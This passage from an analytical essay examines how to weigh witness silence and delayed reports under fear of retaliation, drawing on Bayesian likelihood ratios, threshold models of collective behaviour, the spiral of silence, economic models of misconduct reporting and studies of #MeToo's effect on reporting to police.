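Even a small chance of fear that silences everyone limits how reassuring silence can be. If this fear is equally likely either way, the ratio can never fall below the probability of fear. With a 10% chance of fear, the ratio reaches its minimum of 0.136 at six silences. Without fear, six silences would give a ratio of 0.006.

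The tenfold column does not reverse in the same way. If the wrong occurred and fifty frightened witnesses each still speak 6% of the time, there will be at least one report 95% of the time. It is therefore important to know whether anyone reports under fear, but a listener who has only ever seen silence cannot estimate this.

### When silence points to guilt

The calculations so far assume that fear is equally likely whether or not the wrong occurred. Under that assumption, silence can lose its force as evidence of innocence but can never become evidence of guilt, because whether or not witnesses are afraid, silence is at least as likely if nothing happened as if the wrong occurred.

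That changes if the wrong and the fear tend to go together. A manager who falsifies records has more reason to frighten people than one who doesn't. Suppose the probability of fear is 0.8 if the wrong occurred and 0.2 if it did not, and that fear silences everyone. Ten silences then have a probability of 0.800 if the wrong occurred and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95^10 = 0.679 if it did not. The ratio is 1.18, so the probability that the wrong occurred rises from 10% to about 12%.

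The ratio passes 1 at the sixth silence. With fewer, silence is still evidence against the wrong, as it ordinarily is. As the number grows, the ratio approaches 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which is the strength of fear itself as evidence of the wrong. By then the listener has learned from the silence that people are afraid, and can learn nothing else from it. How a wrongdoer might choose the level of intimidation is a separate problem, because the 0.8 would then depend on what the wrongdoer expects listeners to infer.

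### A report made despite fear

People often give extra credence to someone who speaks at obvious personal risk. This is justified when fear deters false reports proportionally more than true ones. If a frightened witness reports a real wrong with probability 0.06 and a false one with probability 0.001, the likelihood ratio is 60, and one report raises the listener's probability that the wrong occurred from 10% to 87%. This could happen where an investigator will check the facts, because an honest witness then has some hope of vindication and a liar has none.

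If fear leaves the chance of a false report at 0.05 but cuts the chance of a true one to 0.06, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 12%. This could happen if honest witnesses have jobs and colleagues to lose, while the people willing to report anything have already resigned or are backed by a powerful rival of the manager.

To tell which case applies, a listener has to look beyond the witness's courage and ask how much the same punishment would have harmed someone making the story up. In practice, that means asking whether the accuser had protection that the other witnesses lacked, and whether anyone could have exposed a false account.

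### The effective number of witnesses

Survey statisticians have a quick formula for sources that are partly dependent. If n sources each have the same reliability, and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their answers is as precise as an average from this many independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the reports of n witnesses have pairwise correlation ρ, they are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports. This formula comes from comparing the variance of an average of n independent measurements, σ²/n, with the variance when the measurements are correlated, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. It gives n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is, so a hundred witnesses with a correlation of 0.2 count for fewer than five independent ones.

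For witnesses, ρ has to be the correlation between their reports given whether the wrong occurred. In the tenfold model, if it did occur, a witness reports with an average probability of 0.33. Two witnesses both report with probability 0.182, which exceeds 0.33² by 0.073. Dividing by 0.33 × 0.67 gives a correlation of 0.33. Five witnesses are then equivalent to 2.16 independent witnesses, and any number of them is equivalent to at most about three.

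This shortcut works well as a rough warning. One silence has a ratio of 0.69 when fear is possible, and raising 0.69 to the power of 2.16 gives 0.45, close to the exact 0.425. But for fifty witnesses the shortcut's result is much too high, at 0.34 instead of 0.05. If fear silences everyone, it gives 0.47, which is too low because the true figure is 0.93.

The formula also has deeper problems. The correlation is 0.33 if the wrong occurred but only 0.02 if it did not, and the listener doesn't know which to use. The formula discounts reports and silences equally, although fear in this model weakens only the silences. It can reduce the weight of evidence but not reverse its direction, so it can't show when ten silences have begun to point towards guilt. It is a fair way to explain why fifty signatures may be worth less than fifty separate pieces of evidence, but the full calculation is short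 enough that there is little reason to use the formula instead in a serious case.

### When "I would have heard of it by now" is a good inference

Philosophers have studied the same inference mostly without numbers. In *Relying on Others* (2010), Sanford Goldberg asked when someone may reject a claim because they would have heard about it by now if it were true. He called such a belief "coverage-supported". *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup 2013) lists the five conditions that Goldberg thought sufficient for such a belief to be reliable: there is a source, its coverage is reliable, enough time has passed, the source has been silent, and the listener has been receptive to a report.

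Five employees and an auditor could easily satisfy four of these conditions. The employees work beside the manager, months have gone by, none of them has complained, and the auditor reads every complaint. Fear weakens the fifth, reliable coverage. If the manager falsified records, the chance that at least one of five unafraid employees would report it is 99%. If they are afraid, and fear cuts each employee's chance of reporting to a tenth, the chance of at least one report falls to 27%. For an auditor who thinks fear is as likely as not, the chance is 63%, which is far too low to support "I would have heard".

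The auditor's own experience may not reveal the difference. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, stresses that coverage depends on whether the sources are in fact reliable, and that a person can be wrong about this without any sign of the mistake. Levy is writing about laypeople's trust in scientists. He argues that laypeople may ignore an unanswered objection to a scientific consensus if experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved it, they would have changed their minds if it was good enough, and news of the change would have spread.

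The third claim holds only for news that people would bother to pass on. Levy's example is a video claiming that the standard estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, should be 2.45 to 3.98 degrees instead of 2.5 to 4. A viewer can't dismiss the video on the grounds that such a correction would have made the news, because it would have been too small to report. Similarly, an absence of complaints at a workplace may be good evidence that nobody has died on the site but poor evidence that nobody has skipped an inspection.

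Levy also thinks that coverage can survive some censorship. A layperson may know that social media companies remove certain objections and still be justified in rejecting them, provided that experts have seen them and found them unconvincing. This seems right for his case but doesn't apply to frightened witnesses. Removing objections from social media leaves experts free to consider and discuss them among themselves. Retaliation threatens the only people who know what happened, so there is no second group that has privately examined the matter and would have raised the alarm.

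### Absence of evidence

Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that where coverage is good enough, having no adequate evidence for a claim is adequate evidence against it. They reject the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which, if taken literally, would make every silence worthless as evidence. They also point to a probabilistic treatment by the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, whose main example is the fossil record. A fossil intermediate between two species supports the view that they had a common ancestor. Failure to find one must then count against that view, but perhaps only slightly, since few organisms leave fossils and people have found only some of those.

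If a report would raise the probability of a claim, silence must lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in an essay on the website Read the Sequences that the present probability of a claim is a weighted average of what it would become after seeing some piece of evidence and after failing to see it. In the base case, a witness reports with probability 10.5%, which would raise the listener's probability to 57%, and stays silent with probability 89.5%, which would lower it to 4.5%. The weighted average is 6% + 4% = 10%, the listener's starting probability.

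The two changes need not be equally large. If a witness is known to be afraid, their report has a likelihood ratio of 12, but their silence has a ratio of only 0.94 / 0.995 = 0.945. Sober's fossil example has the same asymmetry. It is therefore consistent to treat such a witness's report as strong evidence and their silence as almost no evidence.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reach a similar view. They hold that the standard examples of arguing from missing evidence, which logic textbooks list as fallacies, are weak rather than unsound. This rightly puts the burden on finding out how likely the evidence was to appear.

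### What people infer from one person's silence

Ordinary listeners draw conclusions from silence, and seem to do so fairly sensibly. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, described how they do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked unknowns with a probability attached to each. In their model, a speaker's belief about the question depends on expertise. The speaker also has a bias about what others should believe and faces some pressure to be accurate. The speaker talks when belief and bias agree. When they conflict, the speaker lies if the pressure is low and says nothing if it is high. Silence from a biased but knowledgeable speaker therefore suggests that the truth conflicts with the speaker's bias.

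In the first study, 325 people read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member with no role in finance, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. Half the time the question was whether the reform had improved the nation's wealth, and half the time whether it had worsened the nation's debt. Participants took silence about wealth as a sign that the reform had failed to improve it, and silence about debt as an admission that the reform had worsened it. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the minister or the setting was parliament.

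A separate group of 49 supplied starting probabilities. The network's predictions from these explained 98% of the variation in the eight average answers, though eight is a small number of averages to fit.

The second study was set in a workplace, where the model did worse. In the scenario, Keith said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed an offence such as embezzling money or leaking documents. When Keith was Carl's friend, participants' answers followed the predicted pattern. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicted that his silence would suggest Carl's innocence most strongly if he worked with Carl every day and was asked at an official enquiry. Participants instead drew the stronger conclusion when Keith rarely saw Carl or when he was asked at a party.

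Young and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected Keith to fear repercussions from colleagues for getting one of them into trouble. This explanation is a guess, because they had not found a version of the model that included this pressure and reproduced the results. A programming error also excluded some participants at random, leaving 939 answers from 185 people. Still, the model fitted the answers about politicians and failed on the one scenario in which a speaker might face retaliation for telling the truth.

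The network does not yet include the possibility that a witness is too frightened to speak. Without it, Keith, a knowledgeable enemy of Carl at an official enquiry, would always accuse Carl if he were guilty, so Keith's silence would prove Carl innocent. Now suppose Keith also has an even chance of being too frightened to speak, whatever the truth. He is then silent half the time if Carl is guilty and always if Carl is innocent. The ratio of the first probability to the second rises from 0 to 0.5, so his silence is only weak evidence of Carl's innocence. Young and colleagues recommend adding any overriding reason for silence to the network with its own probability.

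### Witnesses who say only part of what they know

Counting each witness as either reporting or silent leaves out people who speak but hold back part of what they could say. The philosopher Kristie Dotson named this "testimonial smothering" in 2011. *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* (Warman, 2021) sets out the three circumstances in which Dotson thought it typically occurs: the testimony is risky, because a listener could easily misunderstand it and form harmful beliefs; the listener has shown the speaker that they are not competent to hear it; and that incompetence comes, or seems to come, from ignorance tied to the listener's social position. One of Dotson's examples is Black women in the United States who keep quiet about domestic violence because listeners may take it as confirming a racist stereotype.

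Dotson's account mainly concerns speakers' fear that a listener will misunderstand them, rather than fear that the listener will take revenge. Warman suggests widening the idea of risk to include what listeners do as well as what they come to believe, which would cover retaliation. He also thinks the second circumstance is too strict, since a speaker may reasonably expect incompetence from a listener who has not yet shown any. Similarly, a new employee who has heard about the last dismissal may reasonably expect retaliation from a manager they have never met.

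*Testimonial Smothering and Pornography* (Vince 2018) uses the same account to explain why many women don't report sexual assault. According to figures Vince cites from the charities RAINN and Rape Crisis, 68% of rapes and sexual assaults in the United States go unreported, and only 15% in the UK are reported. She also cites a two-year record of crisis-line calls from the late 1970s, in which the most common reason women gave for not going to the police was fear of retaliation and of the police themselves. Other research she mentions found that fear of disbelief was the most common reason. If 15% of assaults are reported, a single silence has a ratio of at least 0.85 even if nobody ever makes a false report, so the absence of a complaint to the police is very weak evidence that no assault occurred.

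When witnesses trim their reports, a listener can mistake a bland answer for a denial. If a frightened employee replies "nothing out of the ordinary" whenever they would otherwise have stayed silent, the answer has the same ratio as the silence, 0.945, but a listener who thinks the witness is unafraid will use 0.42. A partial account may also carry information that a tally of accusations would miss. If employees mention "some trouble with the paperwork" with probability 0.3 when records were falsified and 0.1 when they were not, the remark has a ratio of 3.

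Dotson's account also locates the shared cause in the listener, where investigators may not look. Warman cites research in which women who told health workers about domestic violence met disbelief and blame. A doctor who reacts like that may hear nothing from any later patient, and may conclude that the problem is rare in the district. These silences all depend on the doctor's manner, and the doctor, who is counting the reports, is the person least likely to know it. Warman also notes that many women would prefer the doctor to raise the subject. A patient's silence is weaker evidence that she has not been abused if nobody has asked her directly.

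### Could fear excuse any missing evidence?

An obvious objection is that an accuser with no supporting witnesses can say that the witnesses are afraid, and if silence counts as a sign of fear, nothing could clear the accused.

When fear is equally likely whether or not the wrong occurred, silence never raises the probability of the wrong above its starting value. An accuser who appeals to this kind of fear can at most bring a listener back to 10%, and needs positive evidence to go further. The accuser also can't count the silence twice. Under total fear, five silences raise the probability of fear from 50% to 59%, but the ratio of 0.57 already includes that increase, so it would be a mistake to take 59% as a new starting point and apply the same five silences again.

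The objection has more force against the case where ten silences favour guilt. The weighted average in Yudkowsky's essay implies that if silence from all ten raises the probability of guilt, learning that at least one of them reported must lower it, and here the ratio for "at least one report" is 0.62. A report shows that the group is not afraid, and in this scenario most unafraid groups have no wrongdoing to report. Ten unafraid witnesses also have a 40% chance of producing at least one false report. If the listener knows the exact number of reports, three leave the probability about where it was and four raise it to 76%. An accuser who treats the absence of complaints as damning, but would have treated a lone complaint as damning too, is contradicting themselves.

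The remaining protection is to require evidence of fear other than the silence in dispute. With a 5% chance of fear that cuts reporting tenfold, five silences have a likelihood ratio of 0.06 and lower the probability of the wrong to below 1%. A listener needs a reason, such as a known dismissal, to put the chance of fear at 50% instead. They need a further reason to claim that fear is four times as likely if the wrong occurred, for example that the manager threatened only people who had access to those particular records.

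Events that are certain to have happened can provide evidence of fear. Suppose hospital records prove that three accidents happened at the site, each seen by a different employee, and none of the three employees reported what they saw. If the chances of a report are the same as for the wrong, each missing report is 0.94 / 0.4 = 2.35 times likelier under fear, and the three together raise the probability of fear from 50% to 93%. Laziness or a tedious form might also explain the missing reports, but the reason hardly matters here if it would also have suppressed reports of the wrong.

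If all three employees had reported the accidents promptly, the probability of fear would have dropped to about 0.1%, and the probability of the wrong given silence from five witnesses would again be about 0.16%, almost the same as in the base case. This holds only if reporting the accidents was as dangerous as reporting the wrong. Employees who fill in an accident form without hesitation may still be terrified of accusing their manager of fraud.

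## Waiting for others to speak first

Witnesses who would be safer reporting together can all stay silent, even if each would report as long as the others did. In the earlier example of the decision rule, a witness who had just seen a complainant dismissed expected a gain of 27 from reporting and a harm of 36, and so said nothing. Suppose a second complainant would halve the risk to each, because an employer can't dismiss two people as easily as one. The expected harm falls to 18, and the witness reports. This witness would have reported alone before the dismissal, but now needs another person to report first, and that person may be waiting too.

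### One missing speaker

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 witnesses with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The witness with threshold 0 reports without waiting for anyone else. The witness with threshold 1 then reports, followed by the witness with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have reported.

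If the employer then visibly punishes someone and every threshold rises by one, the thresholds run from 1 to 100. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody speaks. The number of reports falls from 100 to zero, even though the witnesses know exactly what they knew before and each needs only one more person to have spoken before them.

Granovetter made an even smaller change, replacing only the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The first person still acts, but nobody follows, so the total is one instead of 100. He imagined newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds differ by one person. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". If one of a hundred employees complains, their manager may be dealing with one malcontent, or with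 99 other people who were nearly ready to join in.

Everyone will report only if, for every whole number L from zero to one less than the group's size, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. With the raised thresholds, this condition fails at L = 0 because nobody has a threshold of zero. In Granovetter's altered crowd, it fails at L = 1 because only one person has a threshold of one or less.

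Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly, and in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) tested whether that matters. In their model, a person acts half the time when the group has just reached their threshold, and sometimes acts before that point or holds back after it. A little of this randomness made crowds easier to predict, because someone would usually act early and carry the crowd past a gap in thresholds that had stopped Granovetter's crowd. Macy and Evtushenko had expected the randomness to make crowds harder to predict. It could also start a movement in a group with no natural first mover, which they call "spontaneous instigation".

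This is less encouraging for a small team than for a large workforce. With one of their settings, someone whose threshold is 20 percentage points away acts about 2% of the time. About three of the hundred witnesses with raised thresholds would therefore speak by chance in the first round. Among five witnesses who need one, two, three, four and five companions, the chance that anyone speaks in a given round is only about 2%, because one companion is a fifth of the group and even the witness who needs only one is 20 points from their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko likewise found that chance behaviour matters more as groups grow.

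### Hidden opposition

People waiting for others to speak first often do more than keep quiet. They may praise a manager they despise or sign a statement they think is false. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's beliefs in public because one expects social or official penalties for stating them. The students who publicly marked down a dissenting wine taster but privately preferred him were doing this on a small scale.

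Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why major revolutions have taken people by surprise. People who come to dislike their government hide this while the opposition seems weak. A minor event can then make the opposition look slightly larger, which leads a few more people to show their real views, and their example brings out others. Hiding one's views is also a strain, and Kuran said in an interview with Yascha Mounk that this strain varies from person to person. Thresholds therefore vary too, and people who find the pretence hardest to bear will tend to speak early.

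The East European revolutions of 1989 fit this account. Citizens who disliked their communist governments had pretended for years that they didn't, misleading the leaders, foreign observers and each other about the chances of an uprising. This made the governments look invincible, but opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. In the interview, Kuran gives the older example of Lenin, who told an audience a few weeks before the revolution of February 1917 that he would never live to see it.

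Pluralistic ignorance is social scientists' term for a situation in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. Preference falsification often produces it, since people can hear what their neighbours say but not see what they think. But people may also hide their views when they know that others share them. Five colleagues who have told each other in a pub that they distrust the manager may still all praise him at the staff meeting, because none of them wants to be the first to criticise him. An anonymous survey would correct the mistake of people who thought they were alone, but it would do less for these five, who already know that they agree.

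Critics usually object that such models explain better than they predict. Nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, and afterwards almost any outcome will fit some set of them. An uprising can be explained by a chain of low thresholds, and the lack of one by a gap in the chain. Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical tests. Kuran can reply that his theory implies this difficulty, since people who hide their opinions from the police also hide them from forecasters. That reply is consistent, but it means that a failure to predict a revolution can't count against the theory.

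The theory is easier to test on what people say than on when they revolt. It implies that people's private answers should differ from their public ones, and that the difference should shrink when they see others speak. The wine experiment and Asch's studies support both predictions. A listener can reasonably use threshold models as a warning that many people may know something even when no one says it, but not to estimate how close a particular group is to speaking.

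### How much the climate of opinion matters

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence is the related hypothesis that people who think their opinion is in the minority are less likely to express it, because they fear isolation. The opinion then appears rarer than it is, which discourages more of the people who hold it from speaking, and the cycle repeats.

*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a small average correlation, 0.10, between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. If half of all people felt supported and half of all people spoke, this would mean that 55% of those who felt supported spoke, compared with 45% of the rest. The correlation was no weaker online than offline. It was much larger, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives.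 On the same assumptions, 67% of those who felt supported would speak, compared with 33% of the rest.

Employees who all saw the same manager falsify records are closer to the second situation, because they know one another and the matter affects them directly. But these studies measured opinions on political issues and the fear of disapproval, not testimony and the fear of dismissal, so even 0.34 is only a rough guide.

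*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) found a larger gap on Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities, than the average in older studies. It used 439 survey responses from members of twelve political communities, on topics that members considered acceptable to discuss but likely to divide them. Members who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. The choice of divisive topics may partly explain the larger gap. Members were more willing to share a minority view in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more posts.

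Zhao and colleagues also compared what people posted with what members believed. In the largest politics community, 74% of the shared links leaned liberal, but only 59% of active members described themselves as liberal. Judging members by the links would have overestimated the liberal majority by 15 points. Self-silencing is one possible cause, but liberals may just enjoy posting more.

Most of this research measures people at a single point in time, which can show that people who feel outnumbered speak less but not that silence causes more silence. In one of the few tests over time, *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes questioned the same people about unemployment in three waves. The study related changes in how they saw the climate of opinion to changes in their willingness to speak, and found support for the theory's claims about change over time.

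### An open secret

Threshold models take each person's threshold as given. In *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2020; final version 2022) derived the threshold from what a witness stands to gain and lose. In their model, a group can stay silent even when its members all know they have had similar experiences.

In the model, many employees work for one manager. Each has a private experience of him, measured on a scale where zero or more counts as misconduct and higher numbers are worse. The experiences vary around an average that depends on the manager and that employees don't know. An employee who reports bears a fixed burden but gets satisfaction from doing what is right, and this satisfaction grows with the severity of the experience. If an investigator does not punish the manager, the employee also suffers retaliation, which is heavier for more serious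 accusations. The investigator is more likely to act if more employees report.

Invented numbers make this concrete. Let the satisfaction be 3 for each unit of severity, the fixed cost 3, and the retaliation 2 for each unit of severity. Let the chance that the investigator acts equal the share of employees who report. The net gain from reporting is then:

| Severity of the experience | If nobody else reports | If half report | If everyone reports |
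|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 1.3 | −1.7 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| 1.6 | −1.4 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| 3.5 | +0.5 | +4.0 | +7.5 |

An employee should never report an experience with a severity below 1 and should always report one above 3. Between 1 and 3, the right choice depends on what the other employees do. If all the experiences were identical and everyone knew it for certain, there would be two stable outcomes. Either everyone would report because everyone expected it, or nobody would because nobody expected it. The theory does not determine which would happen.

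Cheng and Hsiaw remove this ambiguity by letting experiences differ, even if only slightly. Suppose that everyone reports experiences worse than some cut-off, and consider an employee whose experience is exactly at it. She knows only her own experience, so she can't tell whether it was among the mildest or the worst. To her, the share of colleagues who had a worse experience is equally likely to be anything from none to all, so on average she expects half of them to report.

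That belief determines the cut-off. If it were 1.1, an employee with an experience of 1.1 would expect half of the others to report and would lose 0.8 by joining them. She would stay silent, so the cut-off cannot be that low. The same reasoning rules out every number up to 1.5, where reporting with half of one's colleagues just breaks even. In general the cut-off is:

c / (ω − β(1 − γ/2))

Here c is the fixed cost, ω is the satisfaction, β is the retaliation, and γ is the extent to which reports lead to punishment. In this example, γ = 1.

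Suppose every employee has an experience very close to 1.3. Each would gain 0.9 if all of them reported. They know that their colleagues' experiences are nearly the same as theirs, but almost nobody reports, because 1.3 is below the cut-off. Cheng and Hsiaw call this an open secret. It can arise without pluralistic ignorance, because the employees are right about what the others have suffered and are uncertain only about whether the others will report.

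Heavier retaliation has the same effect here as higher thresholds in Granovetter's crowd. When employees' experiences average 1.6 and vary little, nearly everyone reports. If a visible punishment convinces employees that retaliation would be 2.5 per unit instead of 2, the cut-off rises from 1.5 to about 1.7 and nearly everyone falls silent, but their silence would not show that the manager had reformed.

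### Why only widespread misconduct is "underreported"

Cheng and Hsiaw prove that underreporting occurs if and only if misconduct is widespread. This result depends on their definition of underreporting, which is that a lower cut-off for reporting would make some employees better off and none worse off, given what the manager actually did.

This can happen because the average experience is severe. If the average is 2, with a standard deviation of 1, about 69% of employees have experiences above 1.5 and report. Someone with an experience of 1.4 stays silent because she expects too few others to report, but with 69% reporting, she would have gained 0.3 by reporting too. It can also happen because most experiences are moderately bad and close together, as in the open secret. A slightly lower cut-off would then lead many more employees to report at once, and they would protect each other.

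If the manager mistreats only a few people, there is no such hidden safety. With an average of −1 and the same variation, fewer than 1% of employees have experiences above 1.5. An employee with an experience of 1.4 would lose 1.6 by reporting. She is right that few others would back her up, and a lower cut-off would only expose her to retaliation.

So even under the theorem, a lone victim may well stay silent, and the manager may well escape punishment. The model doesn't count this as underreporting because speaking would have harmed the victim. An employer who wants to hear about every case would use a broader definition. The theorem does establish that nobody can assume a widespread abuse would have come out by now, because numbers protect witnesses only if the witnesses expect each other to report.

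The economists also leave false reports out of the model, because the estimated rate of fabrication is low. The model therefore explains why people stay silent but gives no likelihood ratio for the reports they make. Everyone in the model decides at the same moment, so nobody can wait for others to report first.

### Who goes first

Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, added both false accusers and time. One of their examples is Jerry Sandusky, an American football coach eventually accused of more than a hundred incidents of child abuse. The first report, in 2008, met with disbelief. According to Lee and Suen, the state attorney general told the accuser that the authorities needed more victims before they could charge Sandusky. The police arrested him only after a witness came forward in 2010 about an incident from roughly a decade earlier.

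In the model, a guilty man may harm one person in each of two periods. An innocent man may instead acquire an enemy in each period who is willing to accuse him falsely. The authorities arrest a man only if two people accuse him. True and false accusers want the arrest equally and face the same range of consequences for accusing him, so willingness to face them doesn't by itself distinguish a true accuser from a false one. They differ only in how likely they think it is that someone else will accuse him too. Many sexual offenders repeat their crimes, so a victim has more reason than a false accuser to expect a second accusation.

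Each accuser can report immediately or wait. Waiting avoids a pointless sacrifice if there is no one else, and the accuser can still join in later if somebody else goes first. But if both wait, nothing happens. When delay has no cost of its own, the formula for the choice simplifies, and an accuser reports immediately if:

p × (1 − a) × (1 − C) > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that another accuser exists, a is the chance that that person would report without encouragement, and C is the burden of reporting, on a scale where an arrest is worth 1. The left side is the gain from prompting someone who would otherwise keep waiting, and the right side is the loss from reporting when there is nobody to prompt.

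A higher p gives an accuser more opportunity to wait for someone else, but also more opportunity to encourage that person to report. Lee and Suen prove that the second effect is always stronger, so true victims are more willing than liars to go first. For example, if p is 0.6 for victims and 0.2 for liars, 45% of victims would report immediately, compared with 17% of liars.

This makes an early report more credible. Suppose also that victims of guilty men are as common as enemies of innocent ones. A single prompt accusation then has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If a second person then makes an accusation about a recent event, the ratio for the pair is 7.9. The ratio is only 5.2 if the second accusation concerns an old event, because liars are more likely to have held back at first, so a delayed report is more likely to be opportunistic.

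Lee and Suen conclude that the public is right to be more sceptical of delayed reports, but in their model this depends on victims and liars having the same amount to lose by reporting. Fear of retaliation may mainly affect honest witnesses, who often still work for the accused. If that fear reduced the share of victims who report first from 45% to 10%, while the share of liars stayed at 17%, a larger share of victims than of liars would have waited, and a delayed follow-up would be slightly more credible than a prompt one. Lee and Suen note that a witness may have much less to lose by reporting after leaving the firm. A long delay that ends shortly after the witness resigns is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

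The Sandusky case also shows how requiring corroboration can keep witnesses silent. A witness who hears that one report is not enough has a reason to wait for others to report first. Escrows, which keep reports sealed until a matching one arrives, are meant to remove that reason, though Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) warn that escrows can discourage reporting by making the reports harder to reach.

### What a burst of reports is worth

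If years of silence end in a dozen accusations within a month, the later witnesses were probably reacting to the earlier ones. The timing of their reports then depends on the earlier reports, but the content may still be independent. If the 100 people in Granovetter's first crowd were witnesses, 99 of them would stay silent until someone else spoke, and each could still describe something that nobody else saw.

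In 2014 and 2015, for instance, more than 50 women accused the comedian Bill Cosby of sexual crimes allegedly committed between 1965 and 2008. The clustering of the accusations within two years is evidence about when it became easier to speak, but it provides little evidence about whether the alleged events took place.

The product rule still gives the right weight, because it uses each later report's likelihood ratio *given* the earlier reports. Suppose fear has cut five witnesses' chances of reporting to a tenth of what they were, but one reports anyway and the others see her come to no harm. If their fear disappears, each will report with probability 0.6 if the wrong occurred and 0.05 if it did not. Each further report then has the full ratio of 12, even though that witness would probably have stayed silent without the first report.

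Their silence is also stronger evidence against the wrong once it is safe to speak. If all four still say nothing, the probability of the wrong falls to 4%, as in the base case, compared with 13% when they might have been afraid. It is therefore worth asking the other witnesses again after the first has spoken without being harmed.

The first report may also make false accusations easier. If it raises the chance of one from 0.05 to 0.2, each later report multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 12, and three together multiply them by 27 instead of 1,728. The same happens in Lee and Suen's model, where everyone with an accusation, true or false, joins in once somebody has reported. A prompt second report then multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, only because a second accuser is more likely to exist when the first is a victim than when the first is lying. If later witnesses copy their story from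 the first, their reports add no evidence.

An investigator can often tell whether a later witness's report is independent by finding out what the witness said before the first report became public. A diary entry, a message to a friend or an old complaint in a file can show what the witness said when there was no public report to copy. Details that the press never published help for the same reason. The witness's delay is weak evidence either way.

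### Did #MeToo raise reporting?

The #MeToo movement is the largest recent case of people speaking after others had. It spread in October 2017, after women accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of sexual misconduct, as others described their own experiences on social media. Researchers disagree about how much it changed reporting of sex crimes to the police.

In *The Effects of Social Movements*, Levy and Mattsson (2024) used police data from 31 countries to compare reports of sex crimes with reports of other crimes before and after October 2017, when the MeToo movement began. They also compared countries where the movement was strong with those where it was weak, as measured by Google searches. They estimated that the movement increased reports of sex crimes by about 10% in its first six months. This estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057),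 but a simpler comparison of sex crimes with other crimes across all the countries showed a clearly significant increase of 8%. In an update, Levy and Mattsson (2025) again found an increase of about 10%, which lasted until their data ended 15 to 27 months after the movement began.

Gauthier (2025), in *Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence*, thinks that #MeToo accelerated a change already under way. He used police records from New York, Los Angeles, Cincinnati and Seattle for 2011 to 2019 to study the delay between each crime and its report, which averaged 197 days. The number of crimes committed in 2012 can't change in 2018, so a sudden rise in reports of old crimes must come from a greater willingness to report. He found that the share of victims who eventually report had been rising steadily for years before #MeToo began in October 2017. He estimates that it rose from 30% to 72% over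 the decade and that #MeToo caused about 23% of the increase, or roughly ten percentage points.

The size of that rise is doubtful because it depends on the 30% starting value, an assumption taken from surveys of victims. The main US survey of crime victims suggests instead that reporting stayed about level after #MeToo while the crimes became more frequent. Gauthier takes this as a reason to question the survey, but it could equally be a reason to question his model. His finding of an earlier upward trend is more reliable, since it appears even if he assumes that every victim eventually reports. Levy and Mattsson saw a similar trend in countries with strong movements and allowed for it in their estimates. Both studies find that #MeToo raised reporting, and they differ mainly on whether it was a turning point.

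Reports of old crimes matter most for interpreting silence. Levy and Mattsson found a larger effect on reporting for crimes committed before the movement began than for crimes in general, and Gauthier found an especially large effect for crimes reported more than five years after they happened. These victims had known all along what happened to them, but for years their silence looked the same as having nothing to report.

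It is less clear that they had been waiting for safety in numbers. Levy and Mattsson found no evidence that stigma had fallen or that victims expected a better response from the authorities. Surveys suggested that people had come to see sexual misconduct as more serious and more widespread. That partly fits Cheng and Hsiaw's model, in which public awareness encourages reports because each victim expects more of the others to come forward. But the model concerns several people accusing one man, and the police figures combine accusations against thousands of men. The figures therefore can't show whether a victim had been waiting for someone else to accuse the same man.

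## When the wrongdoer anticipates the witnesses

The calculations with shared fear treated fear as a fixed fact about a workplace, but a manager who frightens employees can think about how their silence will look. In the example where fear was four times as likely if the manager was guilty, silence from all ten witnesses was slight evidence of guilt. Exactly one accusation was overwhelming evidence of innocence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.001, because frightened groups made no accusations and ten unafraid witnesses to a real wrong would almost certainly have made several.

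A guilty manager who understood this could ask a loyal employee to make one accusation that is soon discredited. If every guilty manager who intimidates staff did this, one accusation would have a ratio of about 3.2 and point towards guilt. The right ratio therefore depends on what wrongdoers expect listeners to conclude. Economists deal with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each person correctly anticipates the others and has no reason to change strategy.

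### Judging charges together or separately

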